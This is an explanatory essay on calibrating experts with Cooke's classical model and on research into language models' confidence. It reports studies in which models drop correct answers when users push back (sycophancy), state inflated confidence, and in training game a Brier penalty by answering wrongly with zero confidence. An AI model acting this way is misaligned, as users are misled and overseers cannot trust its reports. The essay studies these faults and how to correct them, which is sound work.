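The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the **classical model**, which weights experts by their record. Before or alongside the real questions, experts answer test questions from their field. The analyst knows the answers to these or soon will, but the experts don't. For each question, an expert gives low, middle and high figures, which she thinks the true value has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance, respectively, of falling below.

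If she is calibrated, 5% of the answers should fall below her low figures in the long run, 45% between low and middle, 45% between middle and high, and 5% above her high figures. The analyst compares her results with these shares by calculating

T = 2M × the sum, over the four bands, of s × ln(s ÷ p)

where M is the number of questions, s is the share of answers that fell in a band and p is the share that should have. T is zero if the shares match exactly. Her accuracy score is the probability that a calibrated expert would get a T at least this large by chance, which the analyst takes from a standard statistical distribution (chi-squared with three degrees of freedom).

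The first two experts below come from *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021). The third expert and all the names are invented. Each expert has answered ten questions.

| | Below low figure | Low to middle | Middle to high | Above high figure | T | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ingrid | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Marta | 1 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 2.98 | 0.39 |
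| Felix | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 15.0 | 0.002 |

Felix was 90% sure of his ranges, but six of the ten answers fell outside them, so he is overprecise. Ingrid's 0.83 is the highest possible score with ten questions, because ten answers can't be split exactly into 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%.

Marta gave the same ranges as Ingrid, but four of her middle figures were exactly right. These better guesses lowered her score because the formula puts an exact hit in the band below the middle figure. Hanea and Nane conclude that such a difference means little and that analysts should worry mainly about scores below about 0.05.

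Even that threshold works only if the test has enough questions. An expert who misses four questions out of ten, two on each side, scores 0.10 and passes. If she misses eight out of twenty, she scores 0.006 and fails. Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 test questions for most studies.

An expert could score well by always giving very wide ranges, so Cooke multiplies the accuracy score by an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. Halving the width of a range roughly doubles its information. If Felix's ranges are half as wide as those of the two women, the three products are in the ratio 0.83 to 0.39 to 0.004, which gives Ingrid 68% of the weight, Marta 32% and Felix 0.3%. In practice, the analyst also sets a minimum accuracy score, so Felix would probably get no weight, even though a client who judged advisers by how sure they sounded might well have preferred him.

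The analyst then combines the experts' probabilities, not the ends of their ranges, for a reason given in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020). Suppose one expert is 90% sure that a number lies between 0 and 1, and another is 90% sure that it lies between 10 and 11. Averaging the ends of their ranges gives 5 to 6, a range just as narrow, to which each expert gives at most a 10% chance. Averaging their probabilities spreads the forecast over both ranges, so the combined forecast is less certain when the experts disagree, as it should be.

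### Does weighting beat treating experts equally?

Cooke and colleagues reviewed 49 studies conducted since 2006, in which 530 experts answered 580 test questions. About three quarters of the experts scored below 0.05.

Nobody can quickly check a panel's forecasts about, say, ice sheets decades from now, so the researchers set the weights using 80% of the test questions and tried them on the rest, repeating this for different splits. Weighting by performance beat equal weighting in 42 of the 49 studies, and its combined score was typically 1.63 times as high. Using the same questions to set the weights and to judge them makes the advantage look larger. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) reported a typical ratio of 3.36 for 33 of these studies with this method.

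On the held-out questions, though, the weighted panels were not better calibrated. Their average accuracy score was 0.43, against 0.54 for panels that weighted everyone equally. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would average about 0.5. The weighted panels beat the equally weighted ones because their ranges were much narrower. An organisation that only wants to remove overconfidence could pool its experts' probabilities equally and skip the test. The test is worth running if the organisation also needs a precise answer.

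The results for single best guesses were similar. The average of the experts' middle figures was typically 1.46 times as far from the truth as the middle figure of an equally weighted pool, and 1.65 times as far as that of a performance-weighted pool. So most of the improvement came from asking experts for ranges and pooling them properly. For example, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The average of their middle figures was 533, while the middle figures of both pools were close to the correct answer of 200.

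Some experts seem to be reliably better than others. Cooke and colleagues shuffled the answers among the experts in each panel 1,000 times, creating imaginary experts who differed only by luck. If luck also explained the differences between the real experts, the real panel's average accuracy score should exceed 95% of the shuffled ones in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20.

### The critics

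Cooke co-wrote both reviews, and others have been less impressed. Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, asked whether the weights encourage experts to report their beliefs honestly. An expert who expects all ten answers to fall inside her ranges, five on each side of her middle figures, would score 0.55. If she deliberately set one range far too high and another far too low, she could raise her score to 0.83.

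Clemen also tested the method by leaving out one question at a time, and found that it beat equal weighting in nine of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Similar tests by Lin and Cheng later gave mixed results. Colson and Cooke reply that such tests are biased against the method. Suppose one expert thinks that a coin lands heads 80% of the time, another thinks 20%, and it lands heads five times in ten. The two experts deserve equal weight. But if the analyst leaves out one tail, the other nine tosses favour the first expert by four to one, and the weighted forecast gives the omitted tail only a 32% chance. The example uses simpler weights than Cooke's, but the problem is real.

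*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) objects to judging Cooke's method by the same score that sets its weights. *Reconciliation of expert priors for quantities and events* (2023) avoids this problem by using a different measure of accuracy to compare methods on 45 of the older studies. The paper's own method almost certainly beat equal weighting, but had only a 66% chance of being better than Cooke's. Because the test left out one question at a time, this result mildly supports Cooke's method.

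A newer criticism is that experts can score badly because the test questions are related. If an economist forecasts growth in ten countries, an unexpected recession that hits them all can produce ten misses. In *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, Calleo (2026) simulated calibrated experts who answered related questions. A test that should wrongly fail 5% of them failed up to 68%. In three real studies, he estimated that 18 to 21 test questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 unrelated ones. So some of the experts in Cooke's reviews may be better calibrated than their scores suggest.

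A simpler compromise, which doesn't require Cooke's statistics, is to average the estimates of the few judges with the best records. In four studies, *The Wisdom of Small Crowds* (2012) found that this did at least as well as averaging everybody's estimates under a wide range of conditions. It also found that people liked the strategy, although they are often reluctant to rely on averages.

### Is it better not to rely on the expert?

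The remedies differ in what they need and in whether they work on someone who thinks she is the exception.

| Remedy | What it needs | Does it work if the expert sees no need for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback and calibration training | Known answers, soon after each judgment | Rarely |
| Considering the opposite | Time, and a prompt from someone | Only if she tries |
| Second opinion | An independent judge of similar skill | Yes, if a rule requires it |
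| IDEA protocol | Several experts and an organiser | Mostly, since a formula combines the estimates |
| Classical model | Test questions with known answers, a skilled analyst and authority to impose the weights | Yes |

An experiment in *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved* supports the remedies that don't rely on experts correcting themselves. Participants usually averaged when they had to combine two other people's estimates. When one of the estimates was their own, they often ignored the other, even though they had received the same feedback about past accuracy. They could evidently combine opinions sensibly, but did it much less well when that meant overruling themselves. Neither having access to their own reasons nor believing themselves superior adequately explained the difference.

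The philosophers Bishop and Trout argue in *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment* (2005) that people should often replace their own judgment with simple statistical formulas. They warn that people abandon a good formula whenever they feel sure that the present case is an exception. Ahlstrom-Vij goes further in *Epistemic Paternalism* (2013). He argues that overconfident people have little motive to adopt a remedy because they think only others need it. Institutions may therefore sometimes impose one without asking them, he concludes. Judges already do this when they keep misleading evidence from a jury. Rules that require police to use blind lineups and record a witness's first statement of confidence work similarly.

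Whoever imposes the remedy may be overconfident too. A hospital director could make everyone follow a bad formula and never learn that it was bad. Cooke's method offers some protection, because the analyst scores the combined forecast on the test questions as if it were another expert. A second-opinion rule has no such check unless someone finds out what happened to the patients.

The evidence also doesn't show that outside remedies are better in every situation. Researchers have mostly tested outside remedies and training separately, on different tasks, and have usually judged outside remedies by the group's answer and training by the individual's confidence. A surgeon who has to decide alone during an operation can't convene a panel, so training may be all she has. But when there is time to ask other people, outside remedies have the advantage of not requiring the overconfident person to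 notice her own overconfidence.

Practitioners also separate what an expert believes from how much the panel should rely on it, which the debate about disagreement usually treats together. Cooke asks experts to accept the method of combining their answers before anyone sees the result. Felix can then keep believing that his ranges were right while agreeing that the panel should give them little weight.

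## Do language models keep and drop their answers as people do?

People usually change their opinions too little when they hear a dissenting one. Users of language models, which learned from text that people wrote, complain of both this fault and its opposite. A chatbot may cling to its first answer, or it may drop a right answer as soon as somebody objects.

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) tested whether one model could have both faults. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, asked a model a question, recorded its confidence, and then asked again without leaving it any memory of its first answer, a method that wouldn't work on people. A later version appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026.

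### Hiding the first answer

The main tests used Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small open model from Google. It answered 2,000 two-choice questions about the latitudes of cities (is Ban Pa Sak at 16.8 or 25.3 degrees?) and got about three quarters right. The researchers measured its confidence by the probabilities it assigned to the two answers, after rescaling them to match its accuracy on other questions.

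The model then saw each question again, with advice from a second language model that the researchers had invented. They decided whether this adviser agreed, disagreed or gave no answer, and told Gemma the adviser's supposed accuracy, which ranged from 50% to 100%. In half of the trials, Gemma could also see its own first answer, and in the other half the researchers replaced that answer with "xx".

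Gemma changed its answer in 32.5% of trials when its first answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was visible. Much of the difference came from trials where the adviser disagreed. Gemma switched in 85.0% of those trials with its answer hidden and 39.2% with it visible. When the adviser gave no answer, Gemma still changed about 12% of its hidden answers, because it picks answers partly at random, but it never changed a visible answer.

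Seeing its answer also raised Gemma's confidence in it by about 21 percentage points. The increase was unjustified because Gemma had drawn its first answer from the probabilities it already assigned to the two options, so seeing the answer again gave it no new information about the city. This is a **choice-supportive bias**, in which confidence in an answer rises only because it was chosen.

People have a similar bias. In one experiment that Kumaran and colleagues describe, people watched a field of moving dots, chose between two directions, and then estimated the exact direction. Their estimates leaned heavily towards the option they had just chosen. In *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators*, Zhuang, Cao and colleagues (2025) looked for the bias in 19 models and also tested 284 people. They found it in models too, though some did better than the people on similar tasks.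 The bias varied a good deal with the prompt's wording and may be weaker in larger models.

### Is the model only copying?

A model might copy a visible answer without processing the question. To test this, Kumaran and colleagues gave Gemma a task it always got right, saying which of two numbers was even. In some trials they replaced its first answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed 74.5% of these planted errors but only 8.8% of its own correct answers, so it was evidently still processing the question. It left about a quarter of the planted errors in place, so copying may explain a little of the effect.

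Another possible explanation was that text in the prompt outweighs what the model learned in training. To test this, the researchers invented cities and listed all their latitudes in the prompt, so that both the facts and Gemma's answer were there. The bias remained, with Gemma changing its answer 17.2% of the time when that answer was visible and 33.2% when it was hidden.

The bias disappeared only when the researchers told Gemma that the visible answer came from another model of similar size. Gemma then changed the answer about as often when it was shown (33.2%) as when it was hidden (31.3%). Gemma should have given another model's answer more weight than its own, because only the other model's answer adds any new evidence.

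Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, found the same preference with a simpler method. They showed six open models (two each from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families) a question with a possible answer, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. The answer appeared either as the model's own reply or as part of the user's message. On average, the models were 16 to 27 points more confident in the answer when it appeared as their own, depending on the measure of confidence.

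The researchers tried every option in this way, including those a model would not have picked. So a model can favour an answer it didn't choose, as long as the conversation attributes that answer to it. The effect varied widely. When they asked for a percentage, it was 35 points for the larger Qwen model and less than 2 for the larger Llama.

### How far should the advice have moved it?

Kumaran and colleagues compared Gemma's final confidence with that of an **ideal observer**, an imaginary reasoner who starts from Gemma's initial confidence and applies Bayes' rule to the advice. The calculation is the one Nora needed when Paul disagreed with her. Suppose Gemma is 90% confident, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time gives the other answer. Its confidence should become

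(0.9 × 0.3) ÷ (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7) = 0.27 ÷ 0.34 ≈ 0.79.

The advice should therefore lower Gemma's confidence by about 11 points. With its first answer hidden, Gemma moved on average 2.58 times as far as the ideal observer after opposing advice, which in this example would lower its confidence by 27 points, to 63%. After supporting advice, it moved only 1.095 times as far as the ideal observer. If the adviser in this example had agreed, Bayes' rule would have raised Gemma's confidence to about 95%, and Gemma would have ended at about 96%.

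Gemma also gave up answers it should have kept. Someone following Bayes' rule switches only if the adviser is more likely to be right than she is. The table shows where Gemma, with its answer hidden, went from mostly switching to mostly keeping its answer.

| Adviser's stated accuracy | Should switch if less confident than | Usually switched if less confident than |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
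| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

The first row is the strangest, because an adviser who is right half the time on two-choice questions is no better than guessing. Some of these switches happened by chance, as some did without advice, but chance can't explain why Gemma switched in 85% of all trials with opposing advice.

The ideal observer assumes that Gemma and its adviser make independent mistakes. But according to the prompt, the adviser had trained on exactly the same data, which implies that the two tend to make the same mistakes. So when Gemma's confidence exceeded the adviser's accuracy, Gemma should have moved even less than the ideal observer did, as Nora should when her mistakes tend to match Paul's.

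People in advice experiments yield too little. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that models may yield too much because developers train them on human preferences, which can make them defer to others. They don't think ordinary flattery explains everything, though. Flattery should make a model overreact to agreement as well as to criticism, but Gemma hardly overreacted to agreement. Flattery also wouldn't explain why Gemma was more likely to keep its own answer when it could see it.

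### What does a model's stated confidence predict?

Most users can't see the probabilities a model assigns to its possible answers, so they can only ask it how sure it is. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, argues that the reply depends more on whether the model is committed to the answer than on whether the answer is right.

Each model first answered a question and rated its confidence. Later it saw its answer again and had to choose between giving it to an imaginary user and saying "I don't know". Kumaran then tested how well the first rating predicted whether the answer was correct and whether the model would give it to the user.

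He measured this by taking pairs of answers, one correct and one wrong, and counting how often the correct one had the higher rating. An uninformative rating scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1. He did the same for pairs in which the model committed to one answer and withheld the other. Across eight models, stated confidence scored 0.16 higher on average for commitment than for correctness. For example, if the correct answer had the higher rating in 60 out of 100 pairs, the answer the model later committed to would typically have the higher rating in about 76.

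In the four models that didn't reason at length before answering, the probabilities they assigned to their answers predicted commitment and correctness about equally well, and predicted correctness better than stated confidence did.

Part of this result could arise even if the model's stated confidence is an honest estimate of correctness. A forecaster who takes an umbrella whenever she gives rain a chance above 50% may be estimating honestly, yet her forecasts will predict whether she takes an umbrella better than they predict rain. To test this explanation, Kumaran removes from each rating whatever the answer probabilities already explain. If stated confidence were only a noisy estimate of correctness, the remainder should predict nothing. It still predicted whether the model would commit, but it predicted correctness no better than chance. This is good evidence against the explanation,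 provided that the answer probabilities capture most of the information the model has.

That condition is doubtful for the four reasoning models (Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2, GPT-oss-120B and Qwen 3 in its thinking mode). They write out their reasoning before answering, which spreads their uncertainty over the whole text and makes the probability of the final answer a poorer measure of it. In four of the seven comparisons Kumaran could make, the models' stated confidence predicted correctness better than that probability did. The gap between commitment and correctness still appeared in 15 of 16 tests.

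Kumaran also examined the internal activity of Gemma 4 31B just after it had answered, before it was told that it would have to commit or abstain. He could use this activity to predict its later choice with a score of 0.94, but whether its answer was correct with a score of only 0.66. When he changed the activity linked to stated confidence, the model abstained more often, though he tried this on only one model.

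Research on people rarely compares how well confidence predicts being right with how well it predicts keeping an answer, so it isn't clear whether their confidence works the same way as models' does. If it does, feeling sure would be a weaker reason to stand firm, since the feeling would partly be a readiness to stand firm. For models, the circularity is fairly plain. A user who asks a model how sure it is, in order to decide whether it should keep its answer, is largely asking whether it will keep that answer.

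### Are models overconfident in the same way as people?

Moore, who studied students' overconfidence with Healy, later helped test 11 language models. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models were 88% confident on average and right 79% of the time. The models also showed the hard-easy effect, as they were overconfident on difficult logic puzzles and underconfident on easier questions about science and reading passages.

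The researchers also invented a task whose difficulty they could control. A model was told someone's sex and current age, guessed the age at which that person would die, and estimated the chance that its guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. Official life tables gave the true chance. When the guess had to be within one year, the models put their chance of being right at 34.2% on average, but the true figure was 9.6%.

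| | Average confidence | Average true chance | Extra overconfidence when a question is 10 points harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five reasoning models | 53.5% | 54.2% | 2 points |
| Six chat models | 66.5% | 52.8% | 7 points |

Claude Haiku 3, one of the chat models, became 10 points more overconfident when a question was 10 points harder, so its confidence barely responded to difficulty. The reasoning models (among them o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4) did much better, but most of them were also more capable than the chat models, so reasoning may not explain the difference. Developers have since replaced nearly all of the 11 models tested.

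*Beyond Confidence* (2026) found the same effect of difficulty in 12 models. Their confidence ranged from 3 points below their accuracy to 41 points above it on standard tasks, and from 20 to 63 points above it on hard ones. Xu, Wen and colleagues report in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* that the confidence of three older models responded less to difficulty than people's does. They also found that a model's confidence changed in stereotyped ways when they told the model to answer as an expert, a layman, or someone of a particular race, gender or age.

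Models may differ more from people in what they learn from doing badly. Cash and Oppenheimer asked people and four models to predict their performance at trivia, sports forecasts, Academy Award predictions and a drawing game like Pictionary. Neuroscience News' *AI Chatbots Overestimate Themselves, and Don't Realize It* reports that the models, unlike the people, didn't lower their confidence after a poor performance. In Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, Cash compares one model to a friend who swears he is great at pool but never makes a shot. But people don't always adjust much either, since the finance executives widened their ranges very little after years of misses. Oppenheimer also thinks models might improve after thousands or millions of trials.

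### Giving way to users

Gemma's adviser gave an answer and had a stated record, but a user who types "Are you sure?" provides neither. A model that changes its answer anyway, to please the user, is **sycophantic**.

*No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) tested a small Qwen model and a small Llama model with several kinds of pushback, including claims of authority and emotional appeals. Under this pushback, the models switched from a right answer to a wrong one about 42% of the time, but from a wrong answer to the right one only 12.5% and 14.0% of the time.

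At these rates, challenging a fairly accurate model makes it much less accurate. If the Qwen model had 70 right answers out of 100 and the user challenged all 100, it would lose 29 and gain 4, leaving 45. Challenges would raise its accuracy only if it had started below about 23%. A model can replace one wrong answer with another, so the low recovery rate doesn't show that the models kept their wrong answers.

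Researchers disagree about whether a challenge with no content can help. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports that such challenges make models abandon correct answers without leading them to fix wrong ones. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) reports that the result depends on how much the model may write before it answers again. With enough room to reason, the model can use the challenge as a prompt to check its work. The two findings may be compatible if the first study gave its models little room, but researchers who fix the length of the reply when testing pushback could easily mistake one for the other.

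Many tests count how often a model changes its answer, without distinguishing between correcting a mistake and giving in to the user. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) tried to separate the two using about 760,000 replays with 11 frontier models. They ran each conversation with and without the user's objection to see how many answers would have changed anyway. One model reworked the problem and corrected itself, while another abandoned correct answers without showing any work.

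Models that resisted a user who asserted the opposite answer weren't especially likely to resist one who merely expressed doubt, so a single ranking of the models would mean little. Models changed their answers much more often when they had been close to undecided, as a Bayesian would. But in the worst-affected cases, about half of the total effect came from questions on which the model had been certain.

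*Certainty robustness* (2026) challenged four models' answers to 200 reasoning and mathematics questions and found large differences in how steady those answers were, which the models' initial accuracy didn't explain. *SycoBench-600* (2026) tested whether seven assistants accepted correct suggestions and rejected wrong ones, and found that assistants more willing to change their answers weren't necessarily better at choosing when to do so. Conciliationists want people to give way to those who are likely to be right, so a model that gives way to everyone doesn't follow their advice.

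In *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026), users pressed models over eight turns. The most common failure among the strong reasoning models was to reason correctly to the right option in writing, but then give a wrong answer. This is almost the reverse of the firefighter experiment, where students kept their conclusion after losing the evidence for it. It resembles someone saying "you're right" to end an argument, although a person usually knows she is doing that.

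Models don't yield to every opponent. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) had ten models hold 60 debates and privately rate their chances of winning after each round. Both sides tended to rate their chances highly, although only one could win. A model may therefore hold out against a rival in a debate but give in to a user who offers no argument.

### Too sure and too yielding at once

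Kumaran and colleagues repeated their advice experiment on other models. Gemma 3 27B and GPT-4o showed both biases. When their answers were hidden and the advice opposed them, their confidence moved 3.40 and 2.44 times as far as the ideal observer's. OpenAI's o1-preview also changed its answer less often when that answer was visible (18.1%) than when it was hidden (42.6%), but the researchers couldn't obtain its answer probabilities, so they couldn't measure its confidence. A small DeepSeek model seemed unable to use advice, and switched more often when the adviser agreed with it.

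The next table compares three models with the ideal observer. A positive number is how many percentage points too confident the model was in its first answer.

| What the model saw | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own answer, no advice | +21 | +14 | +14 |
| Own answer, opposing advice | +9 | +1 | −25 |
| Answer hidden, no advice | 0 | −8 | −15 |
| Answer hidden, opposing advice | −30 | −34 | −31 |

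The top two rows are the better comparison with people, who normally remember what they said. They are also closer to an ordinary chat, where the model's earlier replies stay in the conversation. In the second row, the two biases work against each other. The smaller Gemma ended up slightly overconfident, as people do when they underweight advice. In the larger Gemma, the biases almost cancelled out. GPT-4o changed its answer far too readily, switching in 83.8% of these trials, nearly as often as when its earlier answer was hidden.

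In the third row, being asked a second time was enough to make the larger Gemma and GPT-4o less confident than they should have been, so the advice may not have caused all of the drop in the fourth row.

These models are now old, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on the newest ones. Repeating it would be hard because many companies don't reveal the answer probabilities it requires. The tests by Kumaran and by Huang and Zhang cover newer models and suggest that both problems persist, but they don't compare how much a model's confidence changes with how much it should change under Bayes' rule.

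In the advice experiments, people are too confident before anyone disagrees and revise their answers too little afterwards, so telling them to be less confident should usually help with both errors. The same advice would harm GPT-4o, whose confidence is about 14 points too high before an objection and 25 points too low after one. Lowering its confidence by 14 points throughout would correct the first error but leave it 39 points too low after an objection. Raising it by 25 points to withstand objections would leave it 39 points too high when nobody had objected.

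## Which human remedies work on language models?

Telling a model to be less confident can backfire, but developers can retrain it on thousands of scored answers, and users can discard a conversation and start a new one. Neither is possible with an overconfident human expert. Most tests of these remedies have used small, older models, so they are better evidence of what can work than of how today's best models behave.

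### Rewarding honest confidence

Weather forecasters are well calibrated partly because they state probabilities and soon find out whether it rained. Developers can give a model the same feedback if a computer can check the answers. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many answers, and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, training doesn't reward the model for expressing doubt.

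Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model state its confidence with each answer, and subtracted a Brier penalty from its score:

reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. At 90% confidence, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one loses 0.81.

Suppose an answer has a probability p of being right. The average reward is p × [1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p) × q², which simplifies to

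p² − (q − p)².

The squared gap between a model's stated confidence, q, and its chance of being right, p, is zero only when the two are equal, so the model scores best on average by stating p. A model that is right 75% of the time averages 0.56 if it says "75%" and 0.52 if it says "95%". Because p² rises with p, the model also scores best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

The Brier penalty wouldn't work alone, because a model could give an answer that was sure to be wrong, state 0% confidence and receive no penalty. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that this happens in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*. A small Qwen model trained only on the Brier penalty got almost every question wrong, even easy maths problems on which it scored 95% when trained with Damani's reward.

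Doubling the penalty also caused problems, because giving up then scores better than answering whenever the chance of being right is below 50%. On one set of reading questions, accuracy was 10% on the hard ones and 53% on the easy ones, compared with 21% and 63% for a model rewarded only for being right.

The next table shows how Damani's reward affected Qwen2.5-7B, an older model. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that were right.

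| Training | Accuracy, familiar task | Calibration error | Accuracy, unfamiliar tasks | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 40% | 53 points | 53% | 40 points |
| Rewarded for right answers only | 63% | 37 points | 54% | 46 points |
| Damani's reward | 62% | 3 points | 56% | 21 points |

The new reward barely reduced accuracy. Training with it halved the model's calibration error on unfamiliar tasks to 21 points, which is still about as large as the gap between Nora's 95% confidence and her 75% accuracy. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that couldn't all be right.

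*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) fixed the model's answer first and trained only its stated confidence, which removed the incentive to answer wrongly. For a stated confidence of q, the reward was the logarithm of q if the answer was right and of 1 − q if it was wrong, which also favours honesty. Llama 3 8B's calibration error on trivia fell from 35 points to 2. On medical exam questions, which weren't in the training data, it fell from 45 to 11, but on common-sense questions it stayed at about 29.

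Newer models still have plenty to gain from training. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, both released this year, had worse Brier scores than a forecaster who always says 50%. Models trained with honesty-favouring rewards beat that forecaster in every scientific field tested. Their calibration carried over to new fields, but their discrimination didn't. Such a model can learn how sure to sound in general, but apparently has to learn which claims deserve confidence separately in each field.

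That result doesn't show how much the same training would help the largest models. Bani-Harouni and colleagues tested no model with more than 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), which is small by current standards.

### Credit for "I don't know"

Tests that compare models can also reward guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, argue that grading by accuracy alone encourages models to make up plausible falsehoods. If "I don't know" scores zero, like a wrong answer, a model that always guesses will rank above an equally knowledgeable one that admits ignorance. In an earlier version, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), they propose that each test state how confident a model needs to be before answering.

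In this scheme, a right answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer loses t ÷ (1 − t), where t is the required confidence. If t is 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points. A model with an 80% chance of being right would then average 0.2 by answering, so it should answer. With a 60% chance, it would average −0.6, so it should abstain.

This is closely related to Damani's reward. Tan and colleagues prove that any reward that favours both honest confidence and right answers is equivalent to grading the model at every threshold at once, apart from a possible fixed bonus for being right. Damani's reward is the version that gives low thresholds more weight than high ones.

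*Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (2026) rewarded models for abstaining. Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without badly harming performance, especially in larger models. Made-up answers aren't inevitable, as OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* concludes, because a model can decline to answer when uncertain. But abstaining helps only if the model can tell its good answers from its bad ones. Lena, who was 75% sure of everything, couldn't do this, so she would have to answer every question or none.

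### Asking again from scratch

Police should record a witness's confidence in her lineup choice before anyone reacts to it, because even a casual "good" can inflate it. This remedy is easier to apply to a model, which, unlike a witness, can be asked again without the influence of earlier reactions. A new conversation contains no trace of the model's earlier answer or of anyone's objection, unless the product saves memories between chats.

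Kumaran and colleagues used this to measure Gemma's initial confidence, but they had to correct the raw probabilities, which were too extreme. They divided the logarithm of the odds by 3.3, a figure fitted on questions about the latitudes of cities. This turns a raw 99% into about 80%. The correction did roughly what a table of past results did for Nora, and Gemma's calibration error afterward was 9 points.

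A program could store the corrected figure and apply Bayes' rule to any advice itself, which would avoid Gemma's overreaction to opposing advice.

Most users can't see a model's probabilities, but they can ask the same question in several new conversations and count how often they get the same answer. Bani-Harouni and colleagues compared this method with others by testing Llama 3 8B on trivia questions. The last column shows the chance that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one, where 50% is no better than chance and 100% is perfect.

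| Source of the confidence figure | Calibration error | Right answer rated above wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| Model states its confidence | 35 points | 59% |
| Model reasons step by step, then states it | 31 points | 64% |
| Model lists several answers with probabilities | 16 points | 67% |
| Agreement among repeated answers | 11 points | 82% |
| Model states it after *Rewarding Doubt* training | 2 points | 86% |

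Asking a model the same question repeatedly gave a much better estimate of its confidence than asking how sure it was, and needed no training. But starting a new conversation can't remove overconfidence that came from training, just as recording a witness's confidence right away can't undo the effect of seeing the suspect in a newspaper before the lineup.

### Learning to update

The best human forecasters revise often and usually in small steps, but copying the small steps wouldn't make anyone accurate. A model needs to learn how much each piece of evidence should change its forecast.

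*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tested this with an imaginary flight-booking service. In each of five rounds, a model recommended one of three flights to a simulated user, then learned which one she preferred. The flights differed in price, duration, departure time and number of stops. The user never stated her priorities, so the model had to infer them from her choices.

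An ideal reasoner started by treating all 624 possible sets of preferences as equally likely and updated these probabilities with Bayes' rule after each choice. It picked the user's preferred flight 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five. Human volunteers, tested on some of the same users, improved from 39% to 47%. Several models barely improved, and neither instructions to reason step by step nor 30 rounds of practice helped much.

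The researchers then trained three models on examples. Some examples showed an assistant that always knew the right flight, while others showed the ideal reasoner's recommendations, including its mistakes. The table gives accuracy after five rounds, where guessing would score 33%.

| Training | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 38% | 37% |
| Right answers | 61% | 62% | 53% |
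| Ideal reasoner's guesses | 76% | 75% | 68% |

The ideal reasoner makes mistakes, but it is a better teacher than an all-knowing assistant because it relies only on the user's choices so far, which the model can also see. Early in a conversation, nobody could know the right answer from that evidence. If a user has just chosen a flight that was both the cheapest and the shortest, for example, she may care about price or time. The all-knowing assistant already knows which, so its next recommendation depends on a fact the model can't see.

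The training also carried over to other tasks. Accuracy rose from 36–41% to 59–66% at recommending hotels, and from 43–59% to 69–73% at recommending real products.

Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) examined the same older models more closely in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*. Gemma made the same choice as the ideal reasoner 84% of the time after training on the ideal reasoner's guesses, and 69% after training on right answers. Changing the order of the evidence made no significant difference, as Bayes' rule requires. When the Gemma trained on guesses chose differently from the ideal reasoner, it usually leaned towards the ideal reasoner's second choice.

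Neither result shows that this training would stop a model from giving in to users. The simulated user was the authority on which flight she preferred, so the models never had to decide whether to believe a correction. They might even have learned to accept corrections too readily. Qiu and colleagues also leave open whether the method helps larger models or those that reason at length.

Another finding supports leaving the arithmetic to a program. When the researchers had a model rate the user's preferences and then calculated the recommendation from those ratings, the results were generally better than when the model recommended a flight directly.

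### How calibrated are model forecasters?

Models used to forecast much worse than the best people. *Foresight Arena* (2026) cites 2024 scores from ForecastBench, a test that uses real events. Superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.096, the public 0.121, and the best model 0.136, or 0.122 when given a human crowd's forecast.

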